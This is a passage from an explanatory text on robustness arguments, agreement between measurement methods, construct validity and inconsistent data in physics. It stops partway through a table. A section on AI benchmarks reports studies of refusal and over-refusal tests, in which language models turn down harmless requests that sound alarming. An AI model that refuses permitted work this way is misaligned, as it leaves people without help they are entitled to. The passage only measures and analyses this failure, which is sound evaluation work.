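In practice people rarely know the probability of a shared error. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, proposes a test of diversity that doesn't require methods to be probabilistically independent. A new method adds something if it can distinguish the explanation under test from a rival explanation of the agreement so far. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sets out the conditions, which in plain words are these:

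1. Earlier methods have all found the same result.
2. The hypothesis H explains that agreement, and so does a rival, H′.
3. H and H′ compete, in that accepting H′ leaves nothing for H to explain.
4. If H is right, the new method should almost certainly find the result again. If H′ is right, it should almost certainly not.
5. The new method finds the result.

When all five hold, the probability of H rises. Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis H explains a result E by

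ε(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher the more H leads one to expect E. Condition 4 requires values close to 1, both for H and the new detection and for H′ and its absence.

The standard example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny granules from pollen jittering in water. The cause might have been collisions with water molecules, currents, evaporation, or a sexual drive in the pollen. Mineral dust has no sexual drive, so checking whether it also jittered would help to choose between these explanations in a way that watching more pollen would not.

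Suppose that after the pollen experiments we assign probabilities of 0.2 to molecules, 0.5 to the sexual drive and 0.3 to currents as the cause of the motion. Dust is certain to move if molecules or currents are responsible, but has only a 0.05 chance of moving if the drive is. When the dust does move, the probability of molecules rises to 0.2 / 0.525, or 0.38, and that of the drive drops to 0.05. But the probability of currents also rises, from 0.3 to 0.57. Eliminating one rival raises the probability of every surviving explanation, including any wrong ones, so the next experiment must be able to rule out currents.

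Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, objects to the near-certainty in condition 4. Modellers who are almost sure that a result will survive a change of assumption must already believe that the assumption doesn't matter, so they learn little when the result survives. The objection has some force for mathematical models, but less for experiments. In the dust example, somebody who accepts molecules is certain that the dust will move, but somebody undecided between the three explanations gives movement a probability of only 0.525. Near-certainty isn't necessary for learning either. If the probabilities of movement are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 1, 0.05 and 1, seeing the dust move still raises the probability of molecules from 0.2 to 0.32.

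Harris uses epidemics to illustrate a further difficulty with models. Several models may imply that a treatment programme will eradicate a disease, but the fact that it would do so in the real world explains their agreement only if we also assume that the models are good enough to predict this correctly. Harris argues that Schupbach's account therefore fails for a large class of comparisons, in which the models make incompatible assumptions about the same real system. An instrument's reading also depends on whether the instrument works, but the object under study helps to produce the reading.

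Ruling out possible sources of error one at a time can also mislead. Lehtinen correctly says that if modellers derive a result without some assumption, that assumption wasn't necessary for the result, but an unnecessary assumption can still bias it. Each of the five assumptions in the group-selection models pushed the result in the same direction. A modeller who replaced one of them might have got the same result from the other four, and wrongly concluded that it didn't depend on unrealistic assumptions.

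### When repeating one method is better

The *variety of evidence thesis* holds that, other things being equal, results from independent lines of investigation support a claim more strongly than repetitions of one kind of study. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions in 2003, using a model where an instrument is either perfectly reliable or completely random.

An example with that kind of instrument shows why. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 0.5. An untested instrument has a 0.1 chance of being perfect, and otherwise it gives positive results at random, 20 per cent of the time. Two positives from one instrument have probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2², or 0.136, if the claim is true, and 0.036 if it is false. The claim's probability rises to 0.79. One positive from each of two such instruments has probability 0.28² if the claim is true and 0.18² if it is false, which raises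 the claim's probability to only 0.71. A random instrument rarely produces two positives in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument is perfect. The advantage disappears when the instruments are more likely to be perfect at the start. If each has a 0.5 chance, one instrument used twice gives the claim a probability of 0.96, and two instruments give it 0.97.

In 2013, François Claveau treated an unreliable instrument as biased instead of random, so that it gives the same result whatever the truth. With the numbers above, repeating a measurement on one such instrument leaves the probability at 0.61, and a positive result from a second, independent instrument raises it to 0.71. But Claveau found that the thesis can fail. Suppose two instruments come from the same workshop and are either both sound or both faulty, but the directions of their biases are independent. Then two positives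 give 0.79 again, more than the 0.71 from fully independent instruments.

Real instruments are seldom perfect or worthless, so Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allowed reliable instruments to make random errors and unreliable ones to be systematically biased but still somewhat informative. The thesis still failed in some cases, but in considerably fewer than in the earlier models. It held in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. Osimani and Landes found that whether the thesis holds depends on the ratio of false to true positives for the two kinds of instrument.

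These results support the practice of testing a method against itself before adding others. Repetition is most useful when people know little about an instrument and its faults would show up as scatter. It helps very little against a steady bias, so Regnault changed the glass in his mercury thermometers instead of just taking more readings.

### Agreement as evidence of a single quantity

Agreement between methods may make a particular result more credible. Helgeson (2013), in *The Confirmational Significance of Agreeing Measurements*, argues that it also supports the more basic claim that the methods measure the same property. This support matters most when there is no theory of that property.

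Helgeson treats the amount of agreement as an observation. In his example, somebody weighs an object twenty times on each of two spring scales, and the readings on each scale have a variance of 1. Let d be the difference between the two averages. If both scales measure the same quantity, d is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1, whatever the object weighs. If they measure two unrelated quantities, d can be much further from zero. Helgeson gives each quantity a prior variance of 25, so d has a variance of 25 + 25 + 0.1 = 50.1.

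Comparing the two scales provides evidence that neither could provide alone. A difference of exactly zero is about 22 times as probable under the hypothesis of one quantity as under that of two, since √(50.1 / 0.1) is about 22. A difference of about 0.8 favours neither hypothesis, and a difference of 1 favours two quantities by more than six to one. The exact figures depend on the priors, but close agreement favours a single quantity unless somebody was already confident that the two quantities would be nearly equal.

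Helgeson finds the same reasoning in the history of physics. Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes around shadows and from the colours of thin films, and got nearly the same length. The agreement was evidence for the length, but Young's main conclusion was that light is a wave. In Ptolemy's astronomy, each planet has a small extra circle in its orbit, and the timing of one planet's circle has no connection with another's. Copernicus explained both timings by one motion, the Earth's orbit around the Sun.

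The argument requires that the methods could have disagreed, so the match between mercury and alcohol thermometers at 0 and 100 degrees, where both are calibrated, is no evidence of a common property. The example with the scales also leaves out the possibility that both scales respond to a single quantity other than weight, such as the pull of a magnet under the table. Their agreement would then be evidence of one quantity, but not of the intended one.

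### Perrin and Avogadro's number

The most famous argument from agreement concerns Avogadro's number. Perrin collected thirteen procedures for finding it. In *Les Atomes* (1913) he listed results from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, so the highest was about 25 per cent above the lowest. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Perrin wrote that the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty" (quoted in Castellani, *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*).

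Coincidence is an extremely poor explanation of this agreement. Suppose each procedure could have given any value in a tenfold range, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Two results would fall within 25 per cent of each other about 18 per cent of the time, three would do so less than 3 per cent of the time, and thirteen less than once in a hundred billion. The first few procedures were therefore enough to make coincidence implausible. The agreement could still have come from shared errors or shared assumptions, and using many procedures does little to rule those out.

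The thirteen procedures also provided fewer than thirteen separate lines of evidence. Four used Brownian motion and four used radioactivity. The others used the viscosity of gases, the cloudiness of fluids near their critical point, the blue of the sky, the spectrum of hot bodies, and electrically charged droplets. The four results from Brownian motion were close together, between 6.5 and 6.9 × 10²³, and all above the modern value. Four sound but imprecise procedures could all give high results by chance, but we would also expect this pattern if they shared an error.

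The procedures also shared some theory. Castellani explains that Perrin obtained the common value on the basis of the molecular hypothesis, whatever else each procedure assumed. Any count of the molecules in a mole has to assume that molecules exist, but Helgeson's approach removes most of the worry that this makes the argument circular. If there were no molecules, the formulas would still have produced thirteen numbers, but there would have been no reason for a number calculated from the colour of the sky to match one calculated from radium. However, an error in a formula that several procedures used could have made them agree on a wrong value.

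Philosophers still disagree about how strong the argument was. Castellani reports that Wesley Salmon reads it as an inference to a common cause and Nancy Cartwright as an inference to the most probable cause. According to Richard Dawid, Perrin also needed reasons to think that no explanation without atoms existed, including one that everyone had overlooked. Dawid's requirement is demanding, but it follows from the calculation above, which ruled out coincidence but no other rival explanation.

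### Objections to arguments from agreement

The philosopher Robert Hudson rejects these arguments altogether. He reads Perrin as calibrating procedures against one another, not as arguing from their agreement. Stegenga and Menon note that he also thinks biologists gave up the mesosome because they came to trust one method more than the others, not because they counted methods. Hudson may be right about the mesosome, but the agreement among the earlier methods still needs an explanation, and their shared preparation provides one.

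A slightly altered repetition of an experiment can be far from independent of the original, even when the truth is fixed. If there are no mesosomes, for example, a preparation that creates the appearance of one on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, mistakenly treats such repetitions as independent once we assume that a claim is true. He argues that conditional independence is therefore too easy to achieve, because scientists could reach the highest possible confidence by making trivial changes to one procedure. But he also suggests that the trouble comes from common causes that have nothing to do with the truth. He cites work on voting by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who take such causes into account and find that a large group can sometimes be less reliable than one person. Similarly, in the shared-error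 calculation, ten positives left less confidence than one.

Hudson also points out that people can reach a false conclusion by different routes. Suppose three people in the sixteenth century believe that the Sun goes around the Earth. One trusts the Church, another has read Copernicus and found his arguments weak, and the third has read Ptolemy and found him convincing. One could object that the Church influenced all three, but Hudson replies that modern science has a similar influence on people who believe the opposite today. He is right that a common influence alone doesn't show whether the agreement is good evidence. That depends on whether the methods would have given a different answer if the claim had been false. Trusting the Church would have led to the same answer regardless, and reading Ptolemy probably would have too, because his system reproduced the planets' apparent motions fairly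 well with the Earth at the centre. Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus, by contrast, could have come out either way.

In another of Hudson's cases, ten witnesses report the same six characters on a car's number plate. Somebody guessing would get all six right about once in two billion tries, so Salmon would say that only the truth explains the agreement. But if the driver has a trick plate that displays false characters, the witnesses are all wrong about the car's real number. Their reports are excellent evidence of what the plate displayed. Another witness would read the same plate, so to find out whether it showed the real number, the police need a method that the trick can't affect, such as checking the number stamped on the chassis.

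Hudson describes an invented kind of animal that includes all horses and dogs and nothing else. Genetic tests, visual inspection and experts could all agree about which animals belong to it, even though it is not a natural kind. Agreement can therefore show that several methods respond to the same feature without showing that the feature is a single natural property. Methods of measuring a personality trait or an ability could likewise agree even if its name groups together several different properties.

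Hudson thinks scientists should use different methods to establish different properties of an object. For example, something that is sweet, white inside and crunchy is probably an apple. He also sees little sense in using a less reliable method to confirm the same claim as a more reliable one. But a weaker method can still help. In the original example, a positive result from the usual method gives the claim a probability of 0.80. A second positive result raises this to 0.86, even if it comes from an independent method that gives positive results with probability 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.4 when it is false. People measuring a quantity without a theory often don't know which method is more reliable. They also can't rely entirely on coherence between different properties, because knowing which properties go together is part of the theory they lack.

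The more modest reply to sceptics is that agreement makes a claim more probable without guaranteeing it. Lehtinen defends robustness in this limited sense, in which it adds support but does not by itself justify high confidence. That seems the right standard, provided people remember that the added support can be close to zero, or even negative when the methods share an error.

### Questions to ask about two methods

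Nobody can prove that two methods are independent, but it is usually possible to find the most likely connections between them.

1. Do the methods use the same data or samples? Avery's six tests all used material purified in one way. Two tests of AI models that take their questions from the same web pages have a similar weakness.
2. Did anyone calibrate one method against the other, or both against a third? If so, only agreement away from the calibration points is informative. A thermocouple that somebody has adjusted to match a mercury thermometer at every degree can't confirm the mercury thermometer.
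3. Did the same people design both methods, or people with the same training? The builders of the group-selection models disagreed about the conclusion and still made the same simplifications. It helps to write out the assumptions of each method and mark any that appear in both lists and might be false.
4. Did the investigators know what answer to expect? People look harder for mistakes in a surprising result than in an expected one, and they may stop looking once the expected number appears. Agreement is worth more if the second team fixed its procedure, and its rules for discarding readings, before it saw the first team's result.

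## Checking that tests of the same property agree more than tests of different ones

A strong correlation between two tests is weak evidence that they measure the same property, because tests of different properties can also correlate strongly. A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when people who score high on one test nearly always score high on the other, and close to 0 when the two sets of scores are unrelated. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. This would have looked like good agreement if both sets of ratings had been labelled "intelligence". The raters had probably formed a general impression of each teacher and let it influence all their ratings.

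Scores on two tests also correlate when some other difference between the people tested affects both scores. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Both shoe size and a new vocabulary test would therefore correlate with an old vocabulary test in that school, so the correlation between the two tests wouldn't show that the new one measures vocabulary.

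### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed that psychologists measure at least two properties, each with at least two methods, and look at all the correlations together. They treated every score as depending on both a property and a method, so two scores can be similar because they share either one. Similarity that comes from the method is called a *method effect*.

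Suppose a company measures how sociable and how diligent its staff are, using both a questionnaire they fill in about themselves and ratings by their colleagues. The correlations might look like these invented ones:

| | Sociable (self) | Diligent (self) | Sociable (colleagues) | Diligent (colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable (self) | (0.85) | | | |
| Diligent (self) | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
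| Sociable (colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Diligent (colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are *reliabilities*, each method's correlation with a repetition of itself. The rest of the table allows three comparisons.

1. Different methods of measuring the same property should agree. Here they do, at 0.55 and 0.50.
2. Those two figures should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither property nor method, which are 0.10 and 0.15.
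3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same method, which are 0.30 and 0.35.

The example passes all three comparisons. If the colleagues' two ratings had correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.35, the third would have failed, and we would suspect that the ratings mostly reflected how much the colleagues liked the person they were rating. Campbell and Fiske add a fourth condition, that the properties should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking it requires at least three properties.

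A simple model explains why the comparisons work. Suppose each score is the sum of independent parts: one common to all the scores, one for the property, one for the method, and a remainder. Let g, t and m be the shares of the variance that the first three parts contribute. Then

same property, different method: r = g + t

different property, same method: r = g + m

neither in common: r = g

Subtracting the third line from the first gives the property's share, t, and subtracting it from the second gives the method's share, m. Using the averages from the table, g is about 0.13, t is 0.40 and m is 0.20.

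Campbell and Fiske's real examples look much worse. In one of them, examiners tested knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts with both verbal and pictorial questions.

| Pair of tests | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Same facts, different format | 0.61 (mechanical), 0.51 (electrical) |
| Different facts, same format | 0.63 (verbal), 0.64 (pictorial) |
| Different facts, different format | 0.49, 0.45 |

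Two tests of different facts in the same format agree slightly better than two tests of the same facts in different formats, which correlate at 0.61. Somebody who saw only the 0.61 might have announced a valid test of mechanical knowledge. The averages give g = 0.47 for the common part, t = 0.09 for the facts and m = 0.165 for the format. Dividing these by the average reliability of the four tests, 0.77, shows that the common part accounts for about 61 per cent of the repeatable differences between people, the format for 21 per cent and the facts for 12 per cent. The psychologist P. E. Vernon had arrived at almost the same figures.

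The 61 per cent could reflect real competence that people pick up in industrial workshops, or other things that the four tests share, such as multiple-choice questions, answer sheets, and how hard people try in exams. We can't tell which from this table, but asking the same people to repair a pump and a radio would help.

Low reliability can distort the comparisons, since a noisy test correlates weakly with everything. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, list this among the known weaknesses of the original matrix, along with the lack of significance tests and the vague boundary between a property and a method. The usual correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the mechanical and electrical tests, the corrected correlations are 0.71 and 0.74 between tests of the same facts, 0.79 and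 0.86 between tests in the same format, and 0.63 and 0.59 between tests that share neither, so the conclusion doesn't change. Marsh and colleagues recommend estimating error-free correlations from several indicators of each property and then testing each comparison statistically. Models with a separate factor for every property and every method often fail to produce usable estimates, even on data simulated to fit them.

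A property can also fail this check because its tests correlate too highly with tests of something else. A test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s had parts on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognizing people's states of mind. These parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used different methods. These figures don't support treating social intelligence as a separate ability. Passing the check is never final, because, as Campbell and Fiske point out, investigators can show that a measure differs from the other measures they tried, but not from every possible one.

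### A model of single answers

The comparisons so far use total scores. *Item response theory* is a family of models that predict single answers instead. In the simplest version, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's *latent trait*, an unobserved quantity inferred from the whole pattern of answers, and b is the difficulty of the item. If θ equals b, the chance of success is 0.5. If θ is higher by 1, the chance is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, 0.88.

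The model makes the strong assumption that a test-taker with a higher θ has a better chance on every item, since each test-taker has only one θ. Suppose two AI models take tests A and B, whose items are all equally hard. The first gets three quarters of A right and one quarter of B, and the second does the reverse. Both get half the items right overall, so a single θ predicts 0.5 for every answer and doesn't show which test either AI model is good at. With a separate θ for each test, about 1.1 for an AI model's stronger test and −1.1 for its weaker one, the predictions are 0.75 and 0.25, which match the results. How much the predictions improve when each test has its own θ therefore measures how different the two tests are.

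### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used both approaches on 56 AI benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They ran 53 language models from 31 families on all 56 and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was designed to measure. Seventeen benchmarks fell under four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 fell under seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal.

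They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, the ranking depended on whether models kept to the required answer format. One of these, bAbI, came with an instruction to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52. Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings.

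**Safety tests with the same label often disagree.** The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. Many pairs of refusal tests, pairs of bias tests, and pairs of tests for detecting unsafe content correlated at about zero or below. Answers to individual questions showed a similar pattern. Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them, first using one trait shared by both tests in a pair and then using a separate trait for each test. They scored the predictions by how often a correct answer got a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one. Using separate traits improved this score by 0.032 for pairs of safety tests with the same label and by 0.012 for pairs of capability tests.

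Campbell and Fiske say that when two methods fail to agree, both may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the property may not be a single thing. Desai and colleagues don't choose between these explanations for the safety tests, and they rightly warn against treating weak correlations as proof that a test is badly constructed. One of their bias tests asks who is strong, given only that Maria and John go to the gym together, and another asks whether a described person earns more than $50,000 a year. A model could easily do well on one and badly on the other without either test being faulty.

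Once the researchers excluded summarization, capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly, on average, as those with the same label. Treating two tests as measuring separate traits helped slightly more when both tested reasoning (0.016) than when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge (0.011). The social intelligence test failed in the same way. These benchmarks, with these models, can't distinguish reasoning from knowledge, though the two may still be different things in a language model. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, though the average difference was only 0.04.

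**Refusal and over-refusal scores diverge.** A model scores well on refusal tests by turning down harmful requests, and on over-refusal tests by answering harmless ones that sound alarming. The tests' designers expected that a model could fail either kind, and models that did well on one tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Treating the two as separate traits improved prediction by 0.062, the largest gain for any pair of concepts.

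This is the clearest success in the study, but it is weaker evidence for two properties than it looks. A single property, readiness to refuse, would also produce a negative correlation if it raised scores on one test and lowered them on the other. The shared-trait model can't represent that, because it requires a better language model to score higher on every test. For this reason Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests before fitting, but they mention no such step for over-refusal. The negative correlation could also have arisen if the language model used as a judge misclassified some models' style as refusal. That seems unlikely, since the correlation was −0.48 when a different judge model rescored four of the benchmark suites.

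A test's format affects its results at least as much as the concept it is meant to measure. Some bias benchmarks have separate versions for race and gender. One maker's gender and race tests agreed better than two gender tests from different makers, by an average of 0.72. If the tests measured racial bias and gender bias, the reverse should be true. This comparison is close to a proper multitrait-multimethod design, and the method effect is very large.

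A second analysis covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests. It predicted the correlation between each pair of tests from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a judge model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers distinguished only between judge-graded tests and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

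These last figures are hard to interpret because format and concept overlap almost completely in this group. Judge models graded every refusal test except one, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests, so the "format" coefficient partly reflects the difference between refusing and solving problems. The exception is more informative because it is a multiple-choice refusal test. It ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests did than like the other refusal tests did. A single benchmark is weak evidence, and separating format from concept would require testing several concepts, each in every format.

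The question about Maria and John comes from BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark. The correct answer is that nobody can tell who is strong. A model may answer "John" because it relies on stereotypes or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier factor analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues had suggested the same pattern. BBQ also produces a separate bias score, but developers usually report accuracy, which was the only bias result published with the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Higher accuracy may just mean that the newer model is better at noticing when a question has no answer.

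Desai and colleagues checked whether old models were responsible for their results by splitting the sample at October 2024. Eight of nine main findings held in both halves, and the ninth kept its direction but was no longer statistically certain. Other limits are harder to remove. Benchmark makers often describe the concept they are testing so loosely that nobody can say whether two tests ought to agree. The study covers only single exchanges that a program can score. Its results for rankings and individual answers also sometimes conflict. The CALM bias test and a test of matching database entries rank models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.57, but separate traits predict the models' answers much better than a shared one. The analysis also does not control for general ability, which may raise a model's score on almost every test.

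### Model size as the common factor

*Factor analysis* is a way to find a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations among many scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied it to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between groups was 0.64, and one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the groups shared. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had found a similar factor in other benchmark scores and named it artificial general ability. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size, which is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in a model. Size plays the same role here as age did among the schoolchildren.

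Kearns's alternative puts size into the model explicitly. If n is the number of parameters, each capability f is

f = w × log n + r

where w is how fast that capability grows with size and r is whatever size does not explain. Each puzzle score is then a weighted sum of several capabilities plus an error specific to that group of puzzles. Kearns also stretches the scores near the ends of the scale. If c is the score from pure guessing, a score B becomes

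log [(B − c) / (1 − B)]

With four options, c is 0.25, so scores of 0.30, 0.625 and 0.95 become −2.6, 0 and 2.6. Without this step, gains near the ceiling look smaller than they are. No factor dominates the resulting model. The largest three account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third covers tracking changes over many steps.

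Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion, but his results don't support going that far. Stretching the scores, without adjusting for size, was enough to split the dominant factor into shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the puzzles still have a lot in common among models of equal size. Even where size does explain a correlation, the ability may be real, just as older children really do know more words than younger ones.

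To test prediction, Kearns hid one group of puzzles at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other eighteen. He used the lowest 80 per cent of the hidden scores to estimate how they depended on those capabilities, then predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that summarizes scores without allowing for errors specific to each test, and 3.561 for model size alone. The new method predicted better than the existing one on 12 of 19 groups, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 per cent of it came from a single group, without which the errors are 0.89 for the new method and 0.99 for the existing one. The poor result for size alone is more striking, because Kearns thinks the existing method's main component is largely a proxy for size. That method predicted far better than size did,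 so its components must also reflect a good deal besides size.

### Measures whose parts need not agree

All these checks assume that tests of one property should correlate, but some useful measures don't fit that assumption. Doctors give newborn babies an Apgar score by rating heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and adding the ratings. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of such a composite need not correlate. A baby with a good heart rate and poor breathing is still in trouble, and the total is useful because it combines different signs of trouble.

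One could defend the disagreeing safety tests in the same way, by treating "safety" as a list of separate things we want from a model. Low correlations would then count neither for nor against the tests, and their makers would have to justify the list and its weights some other way. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on refusal and 0.5 on privacy, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights they tie at 0.7, but if refusal counts for 60 per cent, the first wins by 0.74 to 0.68. We can't tell from the correlations between the parts which weights are right, though with Apgar scores a doctor can at least check whether the totals predict which babies need help.

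Even with this defence, two composites that claim to measure the same thing should agree in their totals. If they don't, their makers have combined different lists. The defence also doesn't apply to BBQ accuracy, because the problem there is a strong correlation with the wrong property.

### Networks of expected relations

A high correlation between tests of reasoning and tests of working memory is reassuring if the two are supposed to be related, but a warning if they are not. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down such expectations before they build a benchmark. The idea comes from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who held that a psychological property gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of stated relations to other properties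 and to things people can observe. This idea is part of the study of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

Freiesleben's procedure has four steps. Researchers first specify the network, including which narrow tasks make up a capability and which other capabilities should correlate with it. They then build a benchmark for each task and check it against other benchmarks for the same task. Next, they combine the task scores into a capability score and check whether it correlates with other capabilities as expected. Finally, they resolve any conflicts by changing the benchmarks or the network.

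Freiesleben suggests starting the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. The theory predicts, for example, that reasoning should correlate with working memory. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would contradict that prediction.

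A network requires beliefs about how each property relates to the others, which brings back the theory that investigators were trying to do without. Freiesleben admits that a theory of human minds may not fit language models. Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that Campbell and Fiske devised their matrix partly because the network idea came with no practical method, and that they meant it for testing with little theory behind it. The matrix comparisons require only a belief that two properties differ.

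The network's predictions also have to be specific, stating which correlations should be larger than others. Nearly all benchmarks correlate positively, so a positive correlation between reasoning and working memory would be weak evidence. Even a small network can make specific predictions without a general theory. For example, the designers of over-refusal tests expected them to reveal a failure that refusal tests miss, and that expectation could have turned out wrong.

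When a prediction fails, either the benchmark or the network may be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is sensible for a test like bAbI, whose instructions contradicted its answer key. But as a general rule, it would lead researchers who hold a theory of human abilities to dismiss the evidence most likely to show that language models differ from humans. De Luc took the same risk when he blamed his liquids for not matching the calculated temperature.

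## Testing a disagreement and finding the assumption behind it

Two results can differ without disagreeing. Suppose that one method gives 10.0 and another gives 10.1, each with a stated error of 0.2. The error is a standard deviation, so about two thirds of results should fall within 0.2 of the true value, and sound methods will often differ by 0.1. A common measure of the disagreement between two results x₁ and x₂, with errors u₁ and u₂, is

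z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

For this pair, z is 0.35. If a third method gives 11.0, also with an error of 0.2, its z is 3.5 against the first method and 3.2 against the second. When the errors are correct and independent, z exceeds 3 by chance in only about one in 370 comparisons, so the third result needs an explanation.

### Chi-squared and the Birge ratio

To test all three results together, investigators calculate *chi-squared*, which compares the spread of the results with their stated errors:

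χ² = Σ (xᵢ − m)² / uᵢ²

Here m is the average of the results, with more weight on those that have smaller errors. The three errors are equal, so m is the ordinary average, 10.37. The terms of the sum are 3.4, 1.8 and 10.0, which makes 15.2. For n results with correct errors, chi-squared should be about n − 1, or 2 in this case. The *Birge ratio* is

R = √(χ² / (n − 1))

which comes to 2.75. It is named after Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley who began publishing recommended values of the physical constants in 1929.

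A ratio near 1 means that the results scatter about as much as their stated errors predict. If those errors are correct, three results would give a ratio of 2.75 or more only about once in 2,000 times. The number of results matters too, because a ratio of 1.5 or more comes up by chance about one time in ten with three results but only about one time in a thousand with twenty-one. The ratio also depends on the stated errors. If they were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the same three readings would give a ratio of 0.92, and there would be no disagreement to explain.

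The simplest treatment of a high ratio is to multiply every error by it. Taylor (1982), in *Numerical Comparisons of Several Algorithms for Treating Inconsistent Data*, describes this as a common way to handle conflicting measurements of the constants. In the example, each error grows from 0.2 to 0.55 and chi-squared falls to exactly 2. The average stays at 10.37, but its error grows from 0.12 to 0.32. This corrects a real fault, because an error of 0.12 would have been far too small.

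But it hides the pattern of the results. Three readings of 9.82, 10.37 and 10.92 have the same average, chi-squared and Birge ratio as 10.0, 10.1 and 11.0. The evenly spaced readings suggest that all three methods are noisier than their users thought. The original readings look more like two sound methods and a faulty one, in which case no method supports the average of 10.37.

Taylor objects that the rule enlarges the error of a result that fits well as much as the error of one that fits badly. Enlarging only the third reading's error, to 0.68, also brings chi-squared down to 2, but the average is then 10.09 ± 0.14. Both treatments make the readings consistent, but they give quite different answers because the first attributes the disagreement to all the methods and the second to only one. Taylor compared several such rules on data from three revisions of the constants and concluded that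 the choice of rule mattered much less than which data were included.

Larger errors also make the next disagreement harder to notice. Suppose a fourth method gives 11.0 ± 0.2. Its z is 2.7 against an average of 10.37 ± 0.12, but 1.7 against 10.37 ± 0.32, and few people would investigate a z of 1.7. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, presents this as a choice between safety and precision. According to Bokulich and Bocchi's *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, the committee that took over Birge's work preferred precision because it saw finding discrepancies as the main purpose of revising the constants. That makes sense for researchers who will go on to look for the cause, but an engineer who has to use the number now is better off with the wider error.

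### How often stated errors are too small

Scientists have good reason to suspect the stated errors first. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements of physical constants with later ones and found that physicists consistently underestimated their errors. They counted a new result as a surprise if it fell more than 2.3 stated errors from the old one. If the stated errors had been right, about 2 per cent of new results should have been surprises, but between about 10 and 40 per cent were, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*.

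Part of the reason is how laboratories estimate their errors. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, pointed out that they often based the estimate on a series of readings taken under carefully controlled conditions. Such readings show how much a result varies when nothing important changes, but not how much it would change in another building with other equipment and staff. Youden reported that differences between laboratories were almost always a large multiple of the stated error.

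In the largest survey, *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and calculated z for every pair of measurements of the same quantity. The first row of the table gives the percentages expected if errors followed a normal distribution.

| Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
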